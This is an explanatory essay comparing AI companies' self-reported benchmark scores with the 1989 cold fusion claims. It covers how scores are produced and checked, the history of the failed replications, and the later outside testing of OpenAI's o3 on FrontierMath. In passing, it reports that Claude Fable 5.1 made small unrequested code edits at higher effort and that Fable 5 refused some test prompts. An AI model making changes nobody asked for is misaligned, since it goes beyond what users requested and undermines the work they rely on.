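# AI benchmark scores announced before independent testing: the comparison with cold fusion, and how replication could be required

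## What a headline score claims and what it would mean to replicate it

AI companies usually announce a new model with test scores they measured themselves, and the press reports those scores before anyone outside the company has checked them. Critics compare this with cold fusion, which two chemists announced at a press conference in 1989 and other laboratories then failed to confirm. How well does the comparison hold, and could anyone make AI companies wait for replication?

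A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI model can do. Researchers once compared models mainly in peer-reviewed papers, but Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) find in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts have largely taken over that role. A headline score is the result a developer puts at the front of such an announcement. It is usually developer-reported, meaning that the company that made the model also measured and published the score. An outside score comes from a party that neither made the model nor is controlled by its maker.

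### From the question to the news story

GPQA Diamond is a convenient benchmark to follow because it is one of the simplest, with 198 graduate-level science questions that each have four possible answers. In September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, listed a score of 96.0% on it, which is what 190 right answers would give. Producing that score from the questions involves many decisions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, covers most of them.

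A score does not always cover the full published set of questions. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanied the model's launch, Anthropic dropped 34 of 200 tasks from another benchmark because the original programs themselves did poorly on the hidden tests.

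Most popular benchmarks have public questions that never change, so the questions or answers can end up in a model's training data and the model can score from memory. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic tested one model on problems from mathematics abstracts posted in June 2026, then noted that it had not checked whether the training data overlapped with that month. The usual defence is held-out questions, which the benchmark's owner keeps from developers so that nobody can train on them. But the owner still has to send the questions to the model, often on the developer's servers, and Epoch AI cites weak data security there as a reason to avoid those servers for private benchmarks.

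Whoever runs the benchmark then picks a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, because a name such as GPT-6 Astra can cover several. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) that the checkpoint and most other settings are typically still changing in the last days before a launch.

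A model is tested through a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools, sets time limits and the number of attempts, and extracts its answers. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found four differently worded prompts. Default temperatures, which control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1. Such differences hardly matter for recent models on a multiple-choice test, but they matter a great deal when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

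Test-time compute is the amount of computation a model may use to answer, and companies offer it in "effort" levels. More compute usually improves scores, but Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the coding benchmark FrontierCode at medium effort, because at higher effort it made small unrequested edits that the grader counts as failures. OpenAI's launch page reports the highest score at any effort level. This in itself slightly inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be high partly by luck.

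The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI labelled both figures; a chart showing only the second would give the result of a much easier test. Evaluators also repeat GPQA Diamond, typically 8 to 32 times, but they average the runs, which makes the score more stable without raising it.

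A grader then marks the answers. For GPQA Diamond, a few lines of code find the letter the model chose. For programming, a test suite runs the model's code, and for free text, a second AI model often marks the answers. In reporting on DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic warned that the choice of grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking.

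The result is one percentage among many. At OpenAI, according to Forlini, separate research teams calculate their own metrics and pass them to a central team, which publishes them. The company decides what goes in the chart, and Chan writes in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the easiest way to make a model look good is to show only the benchmarks where it beats the competition. Researchers in other fields guard against such selection with preregistration, in which they publicly record what they will test and how they will analyse it before they know the results.

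Reporters may receive the numbers before the public does. OpenAI gave Fortune and other outlets an embargoed draft of the Astra announcement, which let them prepare stories but not rerun the tests. News reports can also easily omit the test conditions. The Next Web (2026) compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with its predecessor's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from a harness with OpenAI's own memory features and its predecessor's came from the benchmark's standard harness. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) led with Astra's standard-harness score instead.

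A reader outside the company can follow some of these steps, because the GPQA questions are public and footnotes disclose parts of the harness. But the reader usually can't see the training data, the checkpoint, the unreported runs, the model's answer to each question, or the results left off the chart. If the benchmark is internal, the reader can't see the questions either. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that Astra's system card did not even give the number of items in OpenAI's hallucination test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, assembled about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without results for each question, nobody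 can work out what drives a score, so any conclusion drawn from it is unjustified.

### Three claims that one number may support

The narrowest claim, the result claim, is that this system got this score under these settings. There is fair reason to believe it in most cases. Chan criticizes press releases but holds that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, and Epoch AI reports that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match those from independent runs.

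The product claim is that the model customers can use gets the score. OpenAI warns under its tables that it ran its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. At Anthropic the difference has been larger and deliberate. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, describes the two as the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers (automatic filters). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, the version on general sale. Such safeguards also make the scores harder to check. An earlier version, Fable 5, refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, and according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

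The product can also perform better than the test indicates. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) complains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, which ChatGPT does not do. Retaining that reasoning and summarizing history instead of deleting it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

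The ability claim is that the model has the general ability the benchmark is named for. Of these claims, it is by far the most interesting to the public and the hardest to support. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press call about Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, OpenAI means AI that works largely on its own and does most of the work that has economic value better than people do. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, was more careful about its own benchmark. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, and pointed out that the benchmark's games have closed-ended rules and goals, unlike the real world.

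Researchers can test how well benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But rankings from benchmarks of different abilities often agreed as closely as rankings from benchmarks of the same ability. BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did.

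The overlap between reasoning and knowledge could arise because some models are better at everything. If so, a high score is evidence of general strength, and the benchmark's name adds little. Baack and colleagues found that developers present the same benchmark as a measure of different abilities in different announcements, sometimes from the same company.

### Reproduction and replication

Different fields define "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data, and generalizability as the extent to which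 results apply in other contexts or populations. For computer science, *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* records nearly opposite definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery. Under those definitions, a different team "replicates" a result with the original setup and "reproduces" it with a setup it built itself.

In the National Academies' usage, reproducing a benchmark score means running the same model on the same questions with the same settings to see whether the same score returns. This tests only the result claim. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure.

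Replication means testing the same claim again with new questions, a new setup or new data. A tester can replicate the product claim by putting the old questions to the product as customers get it. Replicating the ability claim requires at least new questions. OpenAI supplied some for ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, because it was concerned that its models had already been exposed to the older software flaws. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39.0% on 20 flaws from the previous three months. The drop does not prove contamination, since some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Results on new questions of the same kind are also little evidence of how well a model does other kinds of work, which is a matter of generalizability. An ability claim is a very strong one, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the premise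 that stronger claims need more evidence.

Outsiders often cannot test these claims separately, because paying for access gets them the public model and not the company's internal checkpoint. A matching score therefore supports both the result claim and the product claim. A lower score could mean that the company's number was wrong, the product is different, or the tester's harness was worse. Outside scores also depend on their settings, and Epoch AI cautions that its own may not generalize beyond the conditions it tested under.

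No one should expect a replication to produce exactly the same score, either. The National Academies expect nearly bit-for-bit agreement in many computational reproductions, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and scores from a single unchanged setup varied by about as much. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. Repeating the same questions cannot remove all of it, because some of the error comes from which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include. Anthropic put the standard error on Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks, at 3.5 to 4.5 points even after 700 or more trials per model. Each model's success rate was at least 80% or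 at most 20% on two-thirds of the tasks, so more trials would have added little.

Any rule for accepting scores will accept some false claims (false positives), as when memorized answers pass for ability, and reject some true ones (false negatives). On OpenAI's account, anyone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its 13.3% score was making the second kind of mistake. Requiring stricter proof generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The National Academies also warn that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean the original study was flawed, and that whether a result has been replicated is often a matter of degree.

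People compare AI benchmark announcements with cold fusion because the order of events looks the same: the people with the most to gain made the measurement, reporters heard about it first, and other laboratories could test it only afterwards. The chemists of 1989 also measured heat and then made the much larger claim that nuclear fusion had caused it, much as a company may report a percentage score and then claim general intelligence. The episode is famous mainly for how it ended, with other laboratories trying the experiment and most scientists accepting their findings.

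## Cold fusion: the historical record from 1989 to today

### The experiment

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases millions of times more energy per reaction than a chemical reaction does. The nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees, as in the sun. In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah announced that they had achieved fusion at room temperature in a small glass cell.

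Their fuel was deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron, which they supplied as heavy water (water made with deuterium). Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* described a palladium rod, with platinum wire wound around it, standing in heavy water that contained a lithium salt. An electric current splits the heavy water. Oxygen bubbles off the platinum, while deuterium collects at the palladium and soaks in, because palladium can absorb almost one hydrogen atom for every atom of metal. They hoped that deuterium nuclei crowded into the metal would come close enough to fuse. But the nuclei sit more than twice as far apart in palladium as in a molecule of deuterium gas, which does not fuse.

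The main evidence was heat. Fleischmann and Pons used calorimetry, the measurement of heat, and worked out the cell's output from how much warmer it was than the water bath around it. Some of the electrical power never becomes heat in the cell, because it goes into splitting the water and leaves with the gas. For heavy water this part equals the current times 1.527 volts. "Excess heat" was whatever remained after allowing for it:

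excess power = measured heat − (electrical power in − 1.527 V × current)

A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere takes in 5 watts and should give off about 3.5 watts of heat, so a reading of 4 watts would mean half a watt of excess. This calculation assumes that all the gas escapes. If deuterium and oxygen recombine inside the cell, they release up to 1.5 watts of heat in this example, which the experimenter mistakes for excess heat from fusion. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the report of an expert panel to the US Department of Energy, noted that most of the claimed excesses were well below the maximum that recombination could produce. Closed cells avoid the problem by deliberately recombining all the gas, and most experimenters who used them found no excess.

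Fleischmann and Pons claimed to have produced over 10 watts of heat per cubic centimetre of palladium for more than 120 hours, far more than they thought chemistry could supply. One morning they found an electrode melted and part of the apparatus destroyed. Heat alone does not show that fusion occurred, but fusion should also produce particles that can be detected. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, and tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) and a proton the other half. About one time in ten million, they produce ordinary helium and a gamma ray. One watt of fusion heat therefore comes with about a trillion atoms of helium or tritium every second, and with neutrons that are much easier to detect than the heat. When water absorbs those neutrons, it gives off gamma rays with an energy of 2.22 million electronvolts.

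Pons and Fleischmann reported neutrons, tritium and gamma rays, but about a billion times too few neutrons to account for the heat. They concluded that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an account of Caltech's own attempt in its magazine *Engineering & Science*, quotes the physicist Charles Barnes's remark that the two chemists "were still around to tell their tale", by which he meant that they had not received the lethal radiation expected from that much fusion.

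### Why Utah held a press conference

Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was also looking for fusion in electrolytic cells. He claimed to have found only a small number of neutrons and no heat. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, Jones learned of the Utah work in December 1988 and proposed a collaboration, which never happened. In February the chemists heard that he planned to present his results at a physics meeting in May, and asked him to wait. The two sides agreed to mail their papers to *Nature* together from the Salt Lake City airport on 24 March.

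But Fleischmann and Pons had already sent a paper to the Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry on 11 March, and they submitted a shorter version to Nature without waiting for Jones. On 23 March the University of Utah held its press conference. Jones considered the agreement broken and mailed his own paper the next day.

Money mattered as well as priority. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history sympathetic to cold fusion, mentions anxiety about patents and quotes the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who wrote that the University of Utah's administration encouraged the announcement. A month later the university's president told Congress that $25 million to $40 million would be an appropriate contribution towards a $100 million cold fusion institute in Utah.

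The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal reported the story on the day of the press conference, and CBS called the work "a remarkable breakthrough" that evening. Other laboratories had few technical details to work from. The full paper came out in April, but Messinger and colleagues say that it omitted or was vague about how the palladium was prepared and loaded with deuterium, the shape of the cell and the calibration. When Nature's editor asked for more details of the shorter paper, the chemists replied that they were too busy and withdrew it, although Pons told reporters that the journal had forced them to.

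Fleischmann and Pons also gave no results from control cells, such as an identical cell filled with ordinary water instead of heavy water, or one with platinum in place of the palladium. If a control also seems to produce excess heat, the heat probably doesn't come from deuterium fusing in palladium. Controls like these are inexpensive, and leaving them out made the Utah claim much less credible.

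### The attempts to repeat it

The equipment was so simple that laboratories around the world began within hours. The panel's report lists the heat measurements of 18 groups, five of which found an excess. These are the Utah results and the best-known attempts, with excess heat as a percentage of the electrical power supplied:

| Group | Control cells | Excess heat |
|---|---|---|
| Utah (Fleischmann and Pons) | none | 5–111%, 9 cells |
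| Texas A&M (Appleby) | ordinary water, platinum | 6–30% |
| Texas A&M (Bockris) | platinum | 5–25%, in 3 of 10 cells |
| Stanford (Huggins) | ordinary water | 10–30% |
| Caltech (Lewis) | ordinary water | none, 5 cells |
| MIT (Wrighton) | ordinary water | none, over 200 hours |
| Harwell (Williams) | ordinary water, platinum | none, 11 cells |

At Caltech, two postdocs in Nathan Lewis's chemistry group started the morning after the announcement, working from a newspaper story that left out what the liquid contained besides heavy water. They guessed perchloric acid and, a few days later, lithium perchlorate, but both guesses were wrong. A much-faxed copy of the paper reached them after about a week. They built a replica of the Utah cell by taking its dimensions from a newspaper photograph, using Pons's finger for scale.

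Their attempts matched the Utah experiment more closely as they learned more about it. One cell had the right liquid, current and amount of palladium, with an electrode prepared as Fleischmann's older papers described, and it ran for more than 450 hours. Caltech's physicists supplied a neutron detector 100,000 times more sensitive than Utah's. The group found no excess heat or fusion products, but it found many false signals. A Geiger counter responded to the radium paint on a postdoc's watch, a cell that seemed to run hot had a dying battery in its temperature sensor, and laboratory air contained as much helium as other groups were reporting.

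Lewis also rechecked the Utah calculations. The most publicised figure, four watts out for one watt in, was calculated from an assumed cell voltage of 0.5 volts, which Lewis thought was about six times too low. He also argued that Fleischmann and Pons had failed to stir the liquid, so a thermometer in a warm spot could indicate heat that the cell had not produced. The replica did show such warm spots. MIT's results seem to weaken the stirring criticism, because gas bubbles in its cell mixed the liquid well enough except at low currents.

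Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues (1989), in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*, reported MIT's attempt to reproduce the Utah results. Their first cells, assembled within days, could detect about 0.3 watts of excess heat, and the Utah figures implied at least 1.1 watts. They then ran two matched cells side by side, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water. This setup could detect 40 milliwatts, about half the 79 milliwatts that the Utah figures implied. They saw no excess heat in either phase. A factor of two is a small margin for such a delicate measurement, but the neutron search had a much larger one. Neutrons at the rate Utah reported would have raised the count on one detector to 650 times the background level, and the count did not rise.

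Researchers at Harwell, a British government laboratory, tested palladium rods, castings, beads and ribbons, running cells for up to 33 days, and found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or gamma rays. Their result carried extra weight because Fleischmann was a consultant at the laboratory.

Some laboratories reported success. A Georgia Tech team announced that it had detected neutrons, then retracted the claim after finding that its detector gave false readings as the temperature changed. The heat results from Texas A&M and Stanford are harder to dismiss, since those groups ran controls and saw excess heat only with heavy water. But a third Texas A&M group found no excess heat, and neither did Caltech when it made cells from palladium that Texas A&M had supplied. At Stanford, Walter Meyerhof calculated that his colleague Robert Huggins's cell should not have produced any excess heat, and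 attributed part of the reading to unstirred liquid. After accusations at Texas A&M, a university inquiry found no fraud but said the researchers may have acted hastily, as Benjaminson (1990) reported in *A&M Panel Finds No Evidence of Fraud in Cold Fusion Research*.

### The Baltimore meeting and the Energy Department panel

The American Physical Society held two sessions on cold fusion in Baltimore on 1 and 2 May, less than six weeks after the press conference. Fleischmann and Pons declined to attend. Nearly forty people spoke, and most had found nothing, according to the society's *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989). Lewis presented the Caltech results. His colleague Steven Koonin had recalculated how often deuterium nuclei should fuse on their own. His rate was about a hundred million times higher than earlier estimates but still far too low to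 matter. Koonin ended by accusing the Utah chemists of "incompetence and perhaps delusion".

Jones told the meeting that new measurements supported his much smaller neutron signal. A joint team from Yale and Brookhaven National Laboratory had looked for the same neutrons with a more sensitive detector and seen none. Douglas Morrison of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pointed out that results were mostly negative in Western Europe but often positive in Eastern Europe and Asia. Stephen Kellogg, a Caltech physicist in the audience, suspected that laboratories in some countries were not reporting null results.

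A week later, at a meeting of electrochemists in Los Angeles, Fleischmann and Pons conceded that they no longer trusted their neutron data, but they stood by their heat measurements.

By then the Secretary of Energy had asked for an expert review. The panel visited six laboratories and delivered its final report in November. It said the heat measurements did "not present convincing evidence that useful sources of energy will result", and that no convincing evidence tied the heat to a nuclear process. It called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive" and said room-temperature fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in half a century. It opposed any special funding or research centres.

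Two observations in the body of the report are at least as informative as these conclusions. On its visits, the panel never saw a cell that its owners said was producing excess heat at the time. When groups that reported heat sent their cells or materials to another laboratory, in most cases that laboratory could not confirm the effect.

However, the panel did not declare cold fusion disproved. It said that some observations were "not yet invalidated", and it was sympathetic to modest support for focused, cooperative experiments. This caution was largely due to the panel's co-chairman, Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize and offered to resign unless the report included a preamble he had drafted. The preamble says that scientists can usually confirm or disprove a discovery within months if the experiment is simple, but that even the strongest proponents of cold fusion admitted they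 could not produce it consistently. A good experiment that found nothing could therefore always "be discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons", so the panel could not state categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

### Were the failed attempts replications?

Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the attempts made between March and October 1989 were not genuine replications. In their view, a replication needs a complete protocol and matching conditions, with only deliberate departures, and hardly anyone outside Utah had a complete protocol. They cite the electrochemist Michael McKubre, who knew of only one exact copy of the original experiment. A French-led team carried it out in 1996 and reported excess heat. Two of the three authors, Messinger and Metzler, work in the field on a project funded by the Energy Department, and the three call their history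 "partial", meaning both incomplete and not impartial.

They are right that details were missing, as Caltech's guesses show. But their definition is stricter than the National Academies', which does not require copying the original set-up. It would also protect a claim from criticism for as long as the researchers making it withheld their method. The attempts also became closer to the original experiment. By the end of April Caltech had most of the method, and the MIT group drew on the published paper and on what Fleischmann and Pons had said at scientific meetings.

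Even a perfect recipe may not settle the matter, because scientists judge whether an experiment was done properly partly by whether it gives the right result. When the right result is in dispute, they need a proper experiment to find it, but they cannot tell which experiments were proper until they know the result. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied physicists searching for gravitational waves, called this the experimenter's regress. A believer in cold fusion could blame bad electrodes for Caltech's failure to see heat, and a sceptic could attribute the heat seen at Stanford to bad calorimetry.

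Calibration solves part of this. MIT put a heater of known power in its cell and a neutron source of known strength near its detectors, so it knew that its instruments would have registered the claimed effects. But calibration could not show that the palladium was in the right condition. At a conference in December 1993, American and Japanese groups reported that excess heat appeared only above about 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. MIT had measured about 0.75 in its main cell, so by that standard it never tested the claim.

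Nobody had announced such a threshold in March 1989, and the panel warned in its preamble about conditions added after failures. Proponents also blamed the source of the palladium, the size of the electrodes, the current and the running time. The panel compared these across the laboratories and found no clear difference between those that reported heat and those that did not. If someone names a loading threshold in advance, though, anyone can use it to decide which tests should count without looking at the heat measurements.

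A null result could also be due to chance. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who has long worked on cold fusion, reports that Fleischmann and Pons found excess heat in only 10% to 20% of their electrodes, and complains that MIT tested just one. (MIT's paper describes several in the cruder first phase and one heavy-water cell in the second.) If the true rate is 15%, a laboratory that tests one electrode will see nothing 85% of the time even if cold fusion is real, so its null result is very weak evidence against cold fusion. The chance that all *n* electrodes fail is 0.85ⁿ, which is 20% for ten electrodes and first falls below 5% at nineteen. Getting below 5% takes 29 electrodes if the success rate is 10%, and 14 if it is 20%.

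No single laboratory in the table above reached nineteen cells, but six of the groups that found no heat gave the panel cell counts that add up to about 50. If each cell had a 15% chance of working, the probability that all 50 would fail is about 3 in 10,000.

That calculation treats the cells as independent, which they may not have been. If the result depended on the batch of palladium, ten cells from one bad batch are little better evidence than one. Counting each of the 13 null groups in the panel's table as a single test gives a 12% chance that they would all have missed a real effect, which is too high to rule the effect out. This count also leaves out the groups that reported heat. Counting failures therefore doesn't settle the question, and the case against cold fusion depends a good deal on what was wrong with the positive results.

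The most serious problem was the shortage of fusion products. The panel found no case in which the neutrons, tritium or helium matched the heat. Bad palladium could explain why some cells produced no heat, but not this shortage in the cells that did. Accepting cold fusion therefore means accepting both that nuclei fuse at room temperature and that they do so without the usual products, which the panel treated as separate and equally surprising claims.

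The nuclear evidence that Utah did offer was faulty. Albagli and colleagues showed that the peak in Utah's gamma-ray spectrum was about half the minimum width the detector could have produced, and that the spectrum lacked a feature that real gamma rays of that energy create in such a detector. Fleischmann and Pons then published another spectrum, with the peak at a different energy, but could not say what nuclear process caused it. MIT judged this peak to be an artefact as well. Even Messinger and colleagues call the gamma-ray work a blunder.

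They also argue, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, that scientists should weigh the consequences of each kind of error, as emergency rooms do when they admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy. Wrongly dismissing a cheap, clean source of energy would be an enormous loss. In their view, the panel should therefore have required convincing evidence that the effect did not exist, instead of settling for a lack of convincing evidence that it did. They add that ridicule, some of it published in Nature, drove researchers away and made the verdict very hard to revisit.

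The large possible benefit of cold fusion is a persuasive reason to continue some research, and the panel's support for modest funding partly satisfies that argument. The preamble says that one short but valid period of cold fusion "would be revolutionary". But the possible benefit is a poor reason to believe the claim, because it does not make the effect more likely to exist. It is also no guide to how much to spend, since anyone can promise unlimited energy. The panel estimated that American laboratories had already spent tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion by the time it reported.

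### What has happened since

The heat remained in dispute. In January 1991, The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion* reported that four outside scientists had examined the Utah work and found evidence of excess heat, but no proof that fusion caused it. A small community continued the research, mostly outside the main journals, and came to prefer the name "low-energy nuclear reactions".

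In 2004 the Energy Department reviewed the subject again at the community's request. Nine scientists assessed a paper summarising the best evidence, and the other nine attended a one-day meeting with six research groups. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, summarises their conclusions. The excess power was only a few per cent of the power supplied, so calibration errors might explain it. Helium had been detected in 5 of 16 cases where cells produced excess heat, but at levels close to background. One reviewer thought that low-energy nuclear reactions had been conclusively demonstrated, but most did not. None wanted a federal programme, though nearly all said that agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. According to Messinger and colleagues, though, a third of the reviewers found the evidence for such reactions at least somewhat convincing.

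Google funded the most thorough known re-examination, spending $10 million from 2015 on a team of about 30 researchers who worked in secret until they published in Nature in 2019. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) describes three lines of work. The team heated 420 samples of nickel powder in hydrogen, following a long-standing Italian claim, and found no evidence of excess heat in any of them. It repeated, for weeks at a time, a plasma experiment that had reportedly produced tritium at Los Alamos in the 1990s, and saw no increase in tritium. It tried to load palladium beyond 0.875 deuterium atoms per metal atom, the level at which proponents said fusion might begin, and managed this only twice in several dozen tests.

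In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues reported no evidence of the effect in the tests they could do. They also thought the dismissal of 1989 might have been premature, because nobody had yet reliably created the conditions in which cold fusion was supposed to happen. Their team was well funded, but thirty years after the original claim it still could not do the test that proponents regarded as fair.

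The US government returned to the field soon afterwards. In 2021 ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, observed that there was still no "widely accepted, on-demand, repeatable" experiment. It asked applicants for funding to prioritize detecting radiation over measuring heat, which was sensible because the heat in 1989 had been easy to get wrong, while radiation was hard to explain away. The agency put about $10 million into eight projects, including the one Messinger and Metzler work on.

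In August 2025 Curtis Berlinguette, a leader of the Google-funded work, published a positive result in Nature with colleagues at the University of British Columbia. The experiment also used palladium and heavy water, but it was quite different from Fleischmann and Pons's and did not vindicate their claim. According to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), a benchtop particle accelerator fired deuterium ions into one side of a piece of palladium. Fast ions cause fusion by a mechanism that physicists have known since the 1930s. On the other side, an electrochemical cell much like the one in Utah pushed in more deuterium. This gave the beam more fuel to hit, and the researchers counted about 15% more fusion events.

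Berlinguette claimed "the first clear experimental link between electrochemistry and fusion science". His group counted neutrons and did not measure heat, so it made no claim about excess heat. Nor did it claim that palladium and heavy water produce fusion without the beam, which was the central claim of the 1989 announcement. The reactor is no use as a source of power because it produces about a billionth of a watt of fusion energy for every 15 watts it consumes, according to a summary by Nature Asia. The group has invited other laboratories to use it as a reference experiment.

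## Case reports: AI scores announced first and checked later

Laboratories started testing the Utah claim within hours, because anyone could buy palladium and heavy water. Outsiders can test an AI model only once its maker gives them access. In the cases below, the wait between the announcement and the first outside check ranged from zero to about four months.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI built this benchmark from unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians, so that the answers could not have been in models' training data, and no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. OpenAI did not release o3 that day. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in the livestream that it got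 over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings".

Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark the same day. It added a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support in the fifth revision of its FrontierMath paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. By January, Fortune (2025) had called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

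Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. A university would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to check OpenAI's o3 score by rerunning the test itself.

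Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and got an answer only ahead of the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and many of them did not know.

Access to the solutions could have raised the score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, and a developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by keeping whichever checkpoint or harness scores best. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported accurately, but told critics that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

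OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI reported that it scored about 10% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI said the gap might exist because OpenAI had used a more powerful harness, allowed more test-time compute, or run a different set of questions, since FrontierMath had grown from 180 problems to 290 in the meantime. Wenda Zhou, who works at OpenAI, said the released o3 differed from the December model because the company had optimized it for speed and everyday use.

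The added questions and chance can each explain only part of the drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 right answers. If the larger set kept all 180 and the released o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 additions, it would still have scored about 16%. The two scores are also about four standard errors apart, which is too far for chance to explain the whole drop. Most of the gap must therefore come from the model, the compute and the harness, and an outsider cannot separate the effects of those three without the December model.

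Calling the 25% invented would be unfair, because OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched what Epoch AI later found, as BusinessGhana points out, although the higher one made the headlines. The 10% is also mild evidence against memorization, because OpenAI had access to the solutions to most of these problems, and a model that had memorized them should have scored far higher. This applies to the o3 that went on sale, but not necessarily to the one OpenAI showed in December.

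Other models soon overtook o3. OpenAI released a smaller model, o4-mini, on the same day as o3, and it scored between 15% and 19% in the same round of tests, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*; Scientific American gives the score as around 20%. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at just under 25%. An outside tester had now measured roughly the score that OpenAI had announced for o3 eight months earlier, on a model that customers could use. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added later.

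### The same model on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's second headline score for o3 came from an outside tester, ARC Prize. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on puzzles it does not publish and presented the results at OpenAI's own event. The preview scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces the next version of the benchmark, estimates the cost at $200 per puzzle for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher one.

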